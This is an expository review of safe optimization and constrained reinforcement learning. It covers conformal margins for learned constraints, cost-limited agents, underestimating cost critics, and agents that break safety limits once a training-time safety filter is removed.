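Coverage stayed at 90% or above in only four runs. All four used a fitted formula as the methane reactor's learned constraint and a margin that grew wherever a second model predicted larger errors. The fifth run with this combination had 80% coverage. When the learned constraint was a neural network, the same kind of margin failed in all five runs. A margin that adapts to the plan can therefore work, but only if the model that predicts the errors is right about the plans the optimizer favors.

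The optimizer may find errors mainly because it goes where training data are scarce. A weighted-sum objective favors extreme values of several variables at once, and few training plans combine such extremes. Thind and colleagues also tested restricting the optimizer to mixtures of training plans. Between 5% and 32% of the returned plans for the two chemical plants were still unsafe, compared with averages of 35% and 49% with the conformal margin alone. Scarce data therefore probably explains a good part of the problem, but not all of it. The restriction also gave up more of the objective than any of the margins they compared it with.

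With a coverage target of 99% on the methane reactor, the fitted formula's margin covered all the returned plans, but their objective values were 20% to 26% worse than with a target of 90%. Even with the 99% target, the neural network's margin covered only 76% to 96% of the returned plans.

### An earlier test on the same reactor

Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) had already used the methane reactor to test C-MICL, the method they introduced in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*. C-MICL builds a conformal margin into the optimization problem and adapts the margin's size to the predicted error. With each of four kinds of model, at least 90% of the plans returned for 100 random objectives were safe, as intended. In a comparison by Thind and colleagues, however, C-MICL at its published setting returned unsafe plans for 33% of objectives on that reactor.

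Ovalle and colleagues knew that optimizers can exploit small errors in learned constraints. Their guarantee assumes that, among truly safe plans, passing the learned constraint does not change how likely the margin is to cover a plan. They checked that this held approximately in their experiments and acknowledge that it could fail if the constraint favors regions where coverage is poor.

The two tests used different models, solvers and objectives, any of which could explain the disagreement. Measurement noise may also have contributed. Ovalle and colleagues added random noise to the simulated data, which makes the residuals larger and the margin wider, but they judged the returned plans with the reactor model itself. The part of the margin that allowed for noise may therefore have absorbed some of the fitted model's errors. Their result shows that a conformal margin can protect the returned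 plan in some conditions, but a designer cannot tell from coverage of random plans whether those conditions hold.

### Guarantees for the plan the optimizer returns

An older method, the *scenario approach*, gives a guarantee for the returned plan when the constraint's formula is known and only some of its data are uncertain. The designer draws m random scenarios, such as possible wind loads on a bridge, and requires the plan to satisfy the constraint in all of them. For convex problems with d decision variables, the probability that the returned plan fails in a new scenario is, on average, at most d/(m + 1), as O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) report in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*.

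We can see why by adding one more scenario and optimizing again. If the original plan fails in the new scenario, the plan must change. In a convex problem with d variables, at most d of the m + 1 scenarios would change the plan if removed, and the new scenario is no more likely than any other to be one of them.

With five variables and 999 scenarios, the bound is 0.5%. A program with 1,000 variables, like PILOT4, would need 99,999 scenarios for a bound of 1%. More variables give the optimizer more ways to fit its plan to the particular scenarios. The bound accounts for this, but not for a mistake in the constraint's formula, which is the usual problem with a learned constraint.

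For learned constraints, Thind and colleagues propose *selected-risk calibration*, which tests margins on the plans the optimizer actually returns. In their main experiment it worked as follows:

1. They defined five shapes of margin, from a constant to one proportional to the predicted error, and scaled each so that all five gave up the same amount of the objective.
2. They ran the optimizer on 300 objectives with each shape, tested the returned plans in the simulator, and kept the shape with the fewest unsafe plans.
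3. They fixed that margin, ran the optimizer on 300 new objectives, and tested those plans too.
4. They certified the margin if at most 19 of the 300 plans were unsafe.

The target was a selected risk of at most 12%, or 36 unsafe plans out of 300. The stricter cutoff of 19 allows for luck and for the study having tested 40 margins. With a probability of at least 95%, every margin that passes has a selected risk within the target. This guarantee holds only if the last 300 objectives are not used to design the margin. The simulator serves as a kind of outside check that tests a sample of finished plans before deployment instead of every plan afterwards.

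Of the 40 margins, 28 passed. Thind and colleagues tested 22 of these on 200 fresh objectives each, and the highest rate of unsafe plans was 5.0%. They also tested eight of the failed margins, which had rates between 13% and 20%. For the methane reactor, 22 of the 24 selected margins were constants, the same form as the simplest conformal margin, so getting the size right mattered more than finding a complex shape.

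Another experiment tested a more flexible correction, built directly from the errors at returned plans, against other methods that gave up the same amount of the objective. It had no more unsafe plans than the alternative in 57 of 62 comparisons. The table gives some of the results when every method gave up as much of the objective as C-MICL at its published setting. W-MICL is an older method that fits several models and accepts a plan if enough of them agree.

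| Method | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto | Hanoi water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| C-MICL with the same extra data | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| W-MICL | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Correction from returned plans | 7% | 8% | 10% |

Much of the gain on the methane reactor came from the extra data, since C-MICL's share of unsafe plans fell from 33% to 12% when its error model had the same data. The extra data explains less of the gain on Williams–Otto and almost none of it on Hanoi. W-MICL did slightly better than the new correction on Hanoi, where the learned constraint was much more accurate to begin with. Knowing where the errors are does not remove the need to give up some performance. When the methods could give up only a quarter as much of the objective, 42%, 18% and 35% of the new correction's plans were still unsafe.

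In *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025) use returned plans earlier, while training the model. They solve the optimization problem with the model's current predictions. If the resulting plan breaks the true constraints, training penalizes the predictions that allowed it. Training also penalizes predictions that would rule out the truly best plan, and the designer sets the balance between the two penalties.

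Selected-risk calibration requires many evaluations of the true constraint. Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator runs, which is practical for a reactor model but not for a plan that engineers can test only by building something. The method may also find no acceptable margin at a given cost.

The certificate applies only to the solver and the mix of objectives used in the test. A more thorough solver can return different plans, so it needs a new certificate. If a tenth of future objectives were of a new kind, the selected risk could rise from 12% to as much as 22%. Even if the mix stays the same, the average can hide a high risk in one family of objectives. With five equally common families, the selected risk would be 12% if one family had a rate of 60% and the other four had no unsafe plans. The certificate also assumes that the simulator is accurate, so it doesn't cover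 hazards that the simulator leaves out.

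## What happens when a learning agent is trained under a cost limit?

The optimizers described so far search for a plan directly. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state, by trying actions and observing the results. Designers usually add a safety check by giving the agent a second signal, a cost, and requiring it to keep the expected total cost under a limit.

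This problem is called a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). At each step t, the agent is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ, and receives a reward r and a cost c. It looks for the policy π that solves:

- maximize J_r(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]
- subject to J_c(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

E is the average over all possible outcomes, d is the cost limit, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

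Many experiments use Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks. In one task, a small robot drives to a series of goals among eight hazards and incurs a cost when it enters a hazard. A typical limit is a cost of 25 per episode, a run of up to 1,000 steps.

### A budget is different from a set of safe states

A CMDP limits average cost. One policy might have a cost of exactly 25 in every episode, while another might have a cost of 0 in 19 episodes out of 20 and 500 in the other. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both pass the check.

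Guarantees for these methods usually cover only the expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs while learning stays within the limit on expected cost, but notes that a single run can still exceed the limit.

Going slightly over a cost budget is therefore different from driving slightly off the track. The designer has already accepted an average cost of 25, and an average of 26 is usually only slightly worse. But a policy at the edge of its budget has no slack, so if the agent undercounts cost, the policy will exceed the budget.

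### How agents learn under a limit

The most common approach is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price λ on cost. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe a standard version:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the rewards and costs.
2. It adjusts the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. It updates the price to max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises if the policy is over the limit and falls if it is under.
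4. It repeats these steps until the policy and the price settle.

The penalty weight plays the same role as the multiplier in the KKT conditions. It rises only after the policy has exceeded the cost limit, so the policy may go well over the limit before the weight is high enough. The agent may then become too cautious. A variant called PID-Lagrangian reduces these swings by also responding to the size of the current violation and how fast the cost is rising.

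Trust-region methods limit how far the policy can move in one update. The best known is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017:

1. The agent estimates how changes to its current policy would affect reward and cost.
2. It picks the change with the largest predicted gain in reward, among changes that keep the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one.
3. If the current policy is already over the limit, the agent takes a step that only reduces cost.

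CPO guarantees that one update can exceed the cost limit by at most √(2φ)γε/(1 − γ)², where φ is the largest allowed change in the policy and ε is the largest average change in expected future cost, in any state, from acting as the new policy does. With the settings in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99), the bound is about 1,400 times ε. Even if ε is only 0.01, the bound allows the policy to exceed the limit by 14, so the guarantee holds but is too loose to be of much use when the limit is 25.

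### Why the best policy spends the whole budget

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a boundary theorem for CMDPs with finitely many states and actions. If every policy that would be best without the cost limit d exceeds that limit, then every best allowed policy has an expected cost of exactly d.

The proof mixes two policies. With a limit of 25, it goes as follows:

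1. Suppose the best allowed policy, A, costs only 15.
2. Let B be a policy that is best without the limit. By assumption it costs more than 25, say 65. B must also earn more than A. If they earned the same, A would be a best policy without the limit that nevertheless satisfies it, which the assumption rules out.
3. Before each episode, the agent follows B with probability 0.2 and A otherwise. The expected cost is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 65 = 25, so the mixture is allowed.
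4. The mixture earns more than A, so A was not the best allowed policy.

The limit allows the mixture even though a fifth of its episodes have a cost of 65. The proof works because the limit applies to the average cost, and it would fail if every episode had to stay under 25.

Fan and colleagues' proof uses *occupancy measures*, which record the share of time a policy spends on each combination of state and action. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these shares, so the CMDP is a linear program, and its solutions lie on the boundary for the same geometric reason as those of other linear programs. For a neural network, the theorem holds only if the network can represent a policy as good as the best one overall.

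### An algorithm that aims for the limit

Many learning methods stop short of the limit and leave reward unclaimed. Fan and colleagues designed an algorithm that moves toward the limit from either side. Let g_r and g_c be the gradients of expected reward and expected cost. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, each update moves the policy in the direction:

g_r − (g_r·g_c / ‖g_c‖²) g_c − η(J_c − d) g_c / ‖g_c‖

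The first two terms raise reward without changing cost, at least for small steps. The last term lowers cost when the policy is over the limit and raises it when the policy is under. An ordinary Lagrangian method doesn't push cost up when the policy is under the limit. Its multiplier can fall to zero, but then cost stops affecting the update.

Raising cost toward the limit makes sense only if the limit conflicts with the reward. This algorithm raises it either way, so for the passengers who are most comfortable at 4 units under a limit of 6, it would still drive at 6.

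Fan and colleagues tested the algorithm on the robot task with eight hazards, against two earlier methods, CRPO and ESPO. The algorithm earned the most reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the other two settled well below the limit. They report training curves but no figures for the final reward or cost, and caution that one task does not establish a general ranking. Their main measure is the distance between a policy's cost and the limit, so with a limit of 25, a policy that costs 26 scores as well as one that costs 24.

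The algorithm also has to estimate J_c. If its estimate is 3 too low, it will steer toward a true cost of d + 3.

### Three ways to overspend

A policy can exceed its true budget for three reasons. Let J* be its expected cost under the cost function the designer should have written, J_c its expected cost under the one the designer did write, and Ĵ the agent's estimate of J_c. Then:

J* − d = (J* − J_c) + (J_c − Ĵ) + (Ĵ − d)

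The first difference is a specification error, the only one of the three that is a mistake in the safety check itself. The second is an estimation error. The third is positive when training has not yet brought the agent's own estimate of the policy's cost within the limit.

Belouadah and colleagues' experiments show how far agents can exceed a cost limit even when the cost function is specified correctly. They trained agents with 12 methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, and used the same cost function for training and testing. The standard Lagrangian method finished with average costs between 22.0 and 26.8 on eight tasks and 30.5 on the ninth. It exceeded the limit on four of the nine, about what we would expect if a method targets the limit and is equally likely to end above or below it. CPO finished at 26.9 on the robot task with eight hazards and at 33.3 on a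 harder task in which a car has to press buttons.

The paper's method, CSPO, adds a correction whenever the policy exceeds the cost limit, scaled to how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy. Its average cost was below 25 on all nine tasks. On the four navigation tasks, its final cost was between 23.4 and 24.4, and it earned more reward than any other method that met the limit.

Trained policies that used more of the cost budget did not always earn more reward. On a task with a hopping robot, CSPO earned a reward of 1,692 at a cost of 7.1, while a trust-region method earned 1,597 at a cost of 23.2. This is consistent with the boundary theorem, which describes only the best possible policy.

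### When the agent underestimates cost

An agent usually estimates future cost with a neural network called a *cost critic*. When the agent is over the limit, it favors actions with low estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies in reverse and the costs of the chosen actions tend to be underestimated.

Let Q(a) be the true future cost of action a, and let the critic's estimate be Q(a) + εₐ, where the errors average zero. Let b be the action that is truly cheapest. The lowest estimate cannot be higher than the estimate for b:

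minₐ [Q(a) + εₐ] ≤ Q(b) + ε_b

Averaging both sides removes ε_b, which leaves:

E[minₐ (Q(a) + εₐ)] ≤ minₐ Q(a)

The bias can also build up over time. The critic learns the cost of an action by adding the immediate cost to its estimate for the next state, so it passes on any bias in that estimate. With γ = 0.99, a downward bias of 0.01 at every step can add up to about 1.

Most current methods nudge the policy toward actions with lower cost estimates rather than picking the lowest estimate outright. *Controlling Underestimation Bias* extends the argument to this case by comparing the policies produced by two small updates, the first following the critic and the second following the true costs. The critic's estimate for the first policy is no higher than its estimate for the second, because the first update was designed to lower that estimate. Similarly, the second policy's true cost is no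 higher than the first's. So if the critic does not overestimate the second policy's cost, it does not overestimate the first's either. The argument assumes the condition on the second policy, so it does more to show how a low estimate persists than to show that one must arise.

The researchers therefore also measured the bias by comparing the critic's estimates with the true costs at several points in training. They calculated the true costs by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes and averaging the discounted totals. With both CPO and PID-Lagrangian, the estimates were consistently too low in every environment they show. They plot the shortfall over time but do not give a typical size.

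Their remedy, called MICE, keeps a memory of recent states in which the agent incurred a cost:

1. The agent compares its current state with the ten most similar states in memory.
2. It adds an extra cost that grows with the similarity, so places close to past trouble look more expensive.
3. It compares the critic's estimates with costs from recent runs and raises the extra cost if the estimates are too low, or lowers it if they are too high.

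With MICE, the estimates moved close to the true values, and agents broke the limit much less often during training while earning about as much reward. On four tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit, MICE stayed within the cost limit throughout training. A simpler remedy, which trains two critics and uses the higher estimate, only partly removed the bias.

Some of the improvement may have come from extra caution rather than better estimates. In the paper's worst-case bound, the extra cost has the same effect as lowering the limit. However, agents earned less reward with a fixed extra cost instead, and a fixed cost of 5 led to more violations than a fixed cost of 3. It therefore seems to matter where the agent adds the caution.

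A critic that underestimates costs is easier to correct than a misspecified cost function. In the Lagrangian method that Belouadah and colleagues describe, the agent updates its penalty weight from the costs it actually recorded. If the critic is too optimistic, the recorded costs exceed the limit and the penalty weight rises. But if the cost function is wrong, the recorded costs are wrong too, so training doesn't reveal the problem.

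### When the cost function is wrong

Researchers can measure a specification error by training an agent on one cost function and testing it on another. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) did this with costs that a model learned from comparisons. The model was trained on pairs of episodes, with labels for which episode in each pair was safer and whether each episode was within the limit.

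The Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to learn from comparisons, ranks episodes well but can get the size of their costs wrong. Costs in these tasks often have a long tail, because a robot that hits one obstacle is likely to incur further costs. Suppose the limit on average cost is 20, and four equally likely episodes have true costs of 5, 10, 15 and 70. If the model assigns them 5, 10, 15 and 30, it ranks them correctly and identifies the only episode over 20. But the true average is 25 and the model's average is 15, so the check allows a policy that breaks the limit.

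Li and colleagues trained agents with a Lagrangian method on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the true costs at the end of training for the three navigation tasks.

| Task | Limit | Trained on the true cost | Standard preference model | Binary cost model | Li and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 8.20 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 20.05 | 34.86 |
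| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 4.26 | 37.51 |

The first two columns of results separate specification error from the other causes fairly well. On the Goal task, an agent trained on the true cost finished 0.70 over the limit, which reflects imperfect training or estimation. An agent trained on a cost learned by the standard preference model finished 6.97 over, so most of its excess came from the learned cost. Li and colleagues report that all the agents had satisfied the constraints they trained on.

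The effect was smaller on the three running tasks, where the limit was 5. The standard model led to costs of 5.58, 5.89 and 4.91, so one agent stayed within the true limit.

A wrong cost function can also make an agent too cautious. The binary model, from an earlier method called RLSF, only distinguishes costly from harmless behavior, and Li and colleagues suspect it overestimates cost. On the Goal task, its agent used less than half the budget and earned a reward of 5.78, compared with 23.50 for the agent trained on the true cost.

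Exceeding the cost limit did not reliably increase reward, either. On Goal, the agent trained with the standard preference model earned slightly more reward than the agent trained on the true cost, but on Push it earned less. The simplest explanation for the excess cost is that the model underestimated costs in general, which effectively loosened the limit. The experiment does not show that training steered the agents toward the model's worst errors.

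There is some evidence that training leads the agent toward behavior whose cost the learned model estimates less accurately. Li and colleagues' model pushes the estimated costs of unsafe episodes further above the limit, and they update it during training with labels for the agent's latest behavior. Without those updates, the true cost was 22.70 instead of 18.50 on Goal, and 37.48 instead of 34.86 on Push. As with Thind and colleagues' chemical plants, checking the behavior that the optimizer produced made the constraint more reliable.

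A related problem occurs when a system samples many outputs and returns the best one that passes a learned safety check. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) proves that the returned output can be almost certain to be unsafe even if the check's average error is tiny.

### Training away from the limit

The most direct way to leave a margin is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. Li and colleagues tried this on Goal by training the agent with the standard preference model under limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. The true cost fell, but the agent gave up more reward than with their improved cost model. If a designer learns the limit from people's judgments, there may also be no numerical limit to lower.

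Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from recorded episodes instead of by trial and error. Some of these agents learn to imitate episodes with whatever total cost the designer requests. If the designer requests the limit, the agent relies mostly on recorded episodes whose total cost is almost exactly at the limit. There may be few such episodes, and a small error in imitating one can take the agent over the limit.

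Su and colleagues discard the recorded episodes that exceed the limit and relabel the rest as if each had started with the full budget. With a limit of 10, an episode that cost 4 starts with a budget of 10 and ends with 6 left. The agent learns from all the safe episodes, including those far below the limit.

In a simple driving example, the agent earned reward for speed but incurred a cost when its speed exceeded 10 units. After learning only from episodes at 10 units, it kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit. After learning from all the safe episodes, it drove smoothly just below the limit.

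The method met the cost limit in 35 of 38 tasks. On the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, its average cost was 73% of the limit, compared with 106% for a well-known method that takes a target cost as input. Its average normalized reward was also lower, at 0.42 compared with 0.54. Simply imitating the safe episodes gave a similar average cost, 75% of the limit, but a reward of only 0.34, so relabeling recovered some of the lost reward.

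Leaving room for estimation errors can take up much of the cost budget in long tasks. If an agent underestimates cost by 0.01 per step, its estimated total is 10 too low after 1,000 steps. With a budget of 25, the agent would have to leave 40% unused.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another option, which is to start from a policy already known to be well within the limit. With high probability, every policy the method runs while learning is safe, and the policy it returns has no violation. This addresses violations caused by estimation error and unfinished training, but "safe" still means only that the specified costs stay within the limit.

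Designers can also make the cost function itself more cautious. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model uses a description of the task and the safety rule to write a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule. The researchers test this function on recorded data rather than assume it is reliable, and they measure its caution by the share of safe samples it classifies as unsafe.

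## Does an agent trained with a safety filter stay safe without it?

A safety filter stops each unsafe action before it happens, whereas a cost limit lets a learning agent take the action and penalizes it afterward. Engineers can therefore use a filter to train an agent on hardware they don't want to break. After training, they may want to remove the filter because it takes computing time or needs information that isn't available in the field. The agent then has to avoid unsafe actions by itself, which it may never have learned to do.

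### How a filter works during training

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the current state and proposes an action.
2. The filter tests the proposal and passes it unchanged if it is safe. Otherwise the filter substitutes a safe action.
3. The system carries out the resulting action, and the agent receives the reward for it.
4. The learning rule updates the policy from a record of the step. The record can contain the proposed action or the executed one.

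In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues sort these methods by how they change the action. *Replacement* substitutes an action that need not be similar to the one the agent proposed, such as the output of an emergency controller. *Projection* substitutes the closest safe action. *Masking* removes the unsafe options before the agent chooses. If the speeding vehicle's agent proposes 9 units under a limit of 6, replacement might brake to 2 and projection would give 6. With masking, the agent could not have chosen 9.

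Alshiekh and colleagues built one of the earliest filters of this type, the *shield*, in 2018. They wrote the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen, and converted them into a system that checks each action. The agent submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one, or a random safe action if nothing on the list passes. The computation needed to build the shield grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits only small problems.

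Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. All three methods prevented every violation. Replacement earned the most reward on average and, on the quadrotor, intervened much less often than projection. Projection puts each corrected action on the edge of the safe set, which often left fewer safe actions at the next step.

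### What the agent learns from a correction

Suppose the vehicle's reward is its actual speed, and a projection filter caps that speed at 6 units. Proposals of 6, 8 and 10 all produce a speed of 6 and a reward of 6. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If the record contains the proposed action, the agent has no reason to prefer 6 to 10. Without the filter, the vehicle would drive at whatever speed the agent happened to settle on.

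Some methods differentiate through the filter to calculate how a small change in the proposal would affect the reward. The executed speed is min(a, 6), where a is the proposal. Its derivative is zero when a is above 6, so these methods provide no learning signal for the proposals that need correcting. Markgraf and colleagues found aliasing less harmful when the agent treats the filter as part of its environment and learns the value of each proposal from experience.

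The usual remedy is an *intervention penalty*. If the agent loses k units of reward for each unit of correction, its reward for proposing an action a above the limit is 6 − k(a − 6), which is highest at a = 6. A fixed penalty for any correction also makes 6 better than 10, but it is the same for 7 as for 10, so an agent proposing 10 gains nothing by lowering its proposal slightly. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proportional penalties often worked better than fixed ones or none.

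Recording the executed action instead can also cause problems. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that projection can disrupt Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Q-learning needs no other change if the record contains the proposed action. The agent then learns properly with the filter on, but it is not penalized for proposing unsafe actions.

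*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that an agent trained with a perfect safety filter can perform as well as the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays on at deployment. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever. The proof does not restrict which actions the agent proposes, so it does not show that the agent is safe without the filter.

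### Spacecraft docking with the filter switched off

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training method. They then ran each trained agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

One task is to keep a pendulum upright. In the others, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 meters from another and has to dock with it, moving in two or three dimensions. The main safety rule is a speed limit, which drops from about 0.5 meters per second at 150 meters as the craft gets closer. An agent can break that limit on the way and still dock, as long as it slows to 0.2 meters per second by the end.

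The filters used either replacement or projection. Some relied on a safe region defined in advance, and others simulated a backup controller to see whether it could still keep the craft safe. The table shows the docking results for PPO, an *on-policy* algorithm, meaning it learns only from actions chosen by its current policy. The arrows compare the share of runs that docked with the filter on and off. Violations are the average number of steps per run over a safety limit with the filter off.

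| Task and filter | Docked, no penalty | Violations, no penalty | Docked, with penalty | Violations, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, replacement, fixed region | 85% → 83% | 155 | 88% → 89% | 1.2 |
| 2D, replacement, simulated backup | 92% → 34% | 148 | 73% → 46% | 148 |
| 2D, projection, fixed region | 96% → 23% | 127 | 93% → 80% | 153 |
| 2D, projection, simulated backup | 96% → 19% | 115 | 95% → 77% | 156 |
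| 3D, replacement, fixed region | 60% → 55% | 134 | 94% → 93% | 1.0 |
| 3D, replacement, simulated backup | 50% → 44% | 152 | 89% → 92% | 1.2 |
| 3D, projection, fixed region | 68% → 54% | 133 | 89% → 89% | 6.0 |
| 3D, projection, simulated backup | 3% → 0% | 90 | 3% → 0% | 78 |

Agents trained without an intervention penalty broke the limits on at least two-thirds of their steps once the filter was off, whichever filter they had trained with. The docking rate does not always reflect these violations. In the first row, it barely changed when the filter was removed, even though the craft was speeding for most of the approach.

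Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter "always runs the risk of forming dependence," and that whether a particular agent becomes dependent is partly a matter of chance. But agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty were about as unsafe as those whose filter was removed, with 126 to 175 violations per run. The reward did not depend on the speed limit for either group, so the agents would not have learned the limit without the filter either. While it was on, the filter hid the fact that they had not learned it.

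The intervention penalty nearly eliminated violations in four of the eight settings and had little effect in the others. Training with no filter but a direct penalty for breaking the limits reduced violations to between 0.9 and 1.3 per run in all eight. However, nothing prevented those agents from speeding while they learned, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real spacecraft.

The size of the penalties may explain the difference. The agent lost 0.001 for each step in which the filter intervened and at least 0.1 for breaking the speed limit. When a filter prevents every violation, the agent receives only the smaller penalty, which adds up to 0.1 over 100 interventions, compared with a reward of 1 for docking.

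The scores for the two-dimensional task fit this explanation. With the fixed-region replacement filter on, agents trained without a penalty scored −22.5 and triggered 242 interventions, which is about what we would expect if the craft was slightly over the limit each time. With the simulated-backup version on, they scored +2.0 despite 137 interventions, so violations must have been rare. The intervention penalty removed dependence on the first filter but not on the second, probably because the first filter let more violations through and so exposed the agent to the larger penalty. This is a guess, since Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size for later work.

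Modest differences in docking rates mean little here, because four groups of agents trained on the two-dimensional task without a filter, apparently by the same method, docked in 68%, 69%, 76% and 93% of runs. Such variation is much too small to explain the gap between 1 violation and 150.

Recording the executed action did not help PPO. On the pendulum task, the agents stayed upright for all 200 steps with the filter but only 65 without it. The agents in the docking tasks almost never docked. PPO assumes its data come from its own choices, but the filter chose the corrected actions.

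The study also tested SAC, an *off-policy* algorithm, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy did not choose. Hamilton and colleagues report less dependence on the filter with SAC, but these agents docked in at most 11% of runs in any setting, even with the filter on. An agent that never learned the task has little performance to lose, so the docking results don't show which type of algorithm is more prone to dependence.

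### Robots that have never had a near miss

A newer test that removed the filter produced an even larger failure. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) describes training teams of simulated robots to cross an arena without hitting obstacles or each other. The filter solves one joint problem for the whole team and needs every robot's position and intended action. With 20 robots, the computation takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available for each control step, which is a practical reason to remove the filter.

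In runs with three robots and four obstacles, robots trained by SAC with the safety filter collided in 98.3% of runs when the filter was removed. Every robot still reached its goal, because a collision doesn't end the run in this simulation.

Gadipudi and colleagues identify two reasons an agent trained with a safety filter can be unsafe without it. First, action aliasing leads SAC to overvalue unsafe proposals. Second, the filter keeps robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to get out of one. Adding a penalty or changing which actions are recorded can address the first problem, but neither supplies the missing examples.

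Their remedy for the second is *distillation*, which trains the policy to copy the filter:

1. A program generates artificial states in which robots are close to an obstacle, a wall or each other and moving toward it.
2. A simple controller proposes an action that heads for the goal, and the filter corrects it.
3. The policy learns to produce the corrected action itself. No robot has to enter the dangerous state.

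The table shows results without the filter. The policies were trained with three robots, and the last column shows their results when used unchanged in a team of 16 with two obstacles.

| Training method | Runs with a collision, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Runs with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Learning from executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
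| SAC plus distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| Executed actions plus distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

Learning only from executed actions removed most collisions in the familiar setting. This differs from the PPO experiments, probably because the algorithm here was designed to learn from recorded data. This training method made no difference with 16 robots, where crowding produced states that the training data lacked. Distillation helped in both settings. Each figure comes from 300 runs, so a true collision rate of about 1% could produce a result of zero.

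The last column also shows that distillation alone produced the fewest collisions in the larger team, and that adding either reward-based method produced more. When Gadipudi and colleagues gave reward more weight relative to distillation, robots reached up to 97.9% of their goals and still had no collisions in the training setting. But collisions in the larger team increased, which a test limited to the training setting would have missed.

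CBF-RL, a 2025 method, combines an intervention penalty with a reward for respecting the filter's constraints. When rerun with a single robot, it worked well, with collisions in at most 4% of runs. With three robots and four obstacles, its collision rate was 44.0%, compared with 98.3% for SAC, but the robots reached only 11.4% of their goals. Every route through a crowded crossing passes close to another robot or an obstacle, so the safety terms discouraged the robots from crossing at all.

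If the filter would allow an unsafe action, a policy distilled from it learns to allow that action too, so the policy is not an independent check. Gadipudi and colleagues prove a limit on how far a policy that copies the filter imperfectly can cross the filter's safety margin, but the proof assumes the filter's constraints are correct. It also applies to robots that set their velocity directly, whereas the robots in the table control their acceleration. The evidence for those robots is experimental. It includes flights with small quadrotors, where every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 attempts.

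### Training without a filter is a different test

Some studies remove the filter before training instead of afterwards. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose both a control action and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication but give errors more time to grow. The filter predicts the state at the end of the wait. If the predicted state is unsafe, the filter replaces the agent's choices with a standard stabilizing controller and the shortest wait.

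When the researchers disabled both the filter and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a simulated quadrotor. The quadrotor also strayed about three times as far from its target position. Training with the filter evidently led to better policies, but the comparison is between agents that had the filter and agents that never did, so we can't tell from it how the filtered agents would behave if someone switched the filter off. We also can't separate the filter's effect from the penalty's, because the researchers removed both at once.

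Other studies also support training with a filter if it will stay on in deployment. In an experiment from *FAITH* (2026), agents that had not trained with the filter earned less reward and were slightly less safe. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, so that the agent learns to "cooperate with the filter." Adapting to a filter helps an agent while the filter is on. Some of the docking agents, which had also adapted to their filter, docked in over 90% of runs until it was removed.

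### A filter that hardly ever intervenes

Interventions often become rarer during training, which can make the filter look unnecessary. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an agent steering a drifting car needed heavy correction at first and much less later. Krasowski and colleagues found that penalizing interventions gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate for both replacement and projection.

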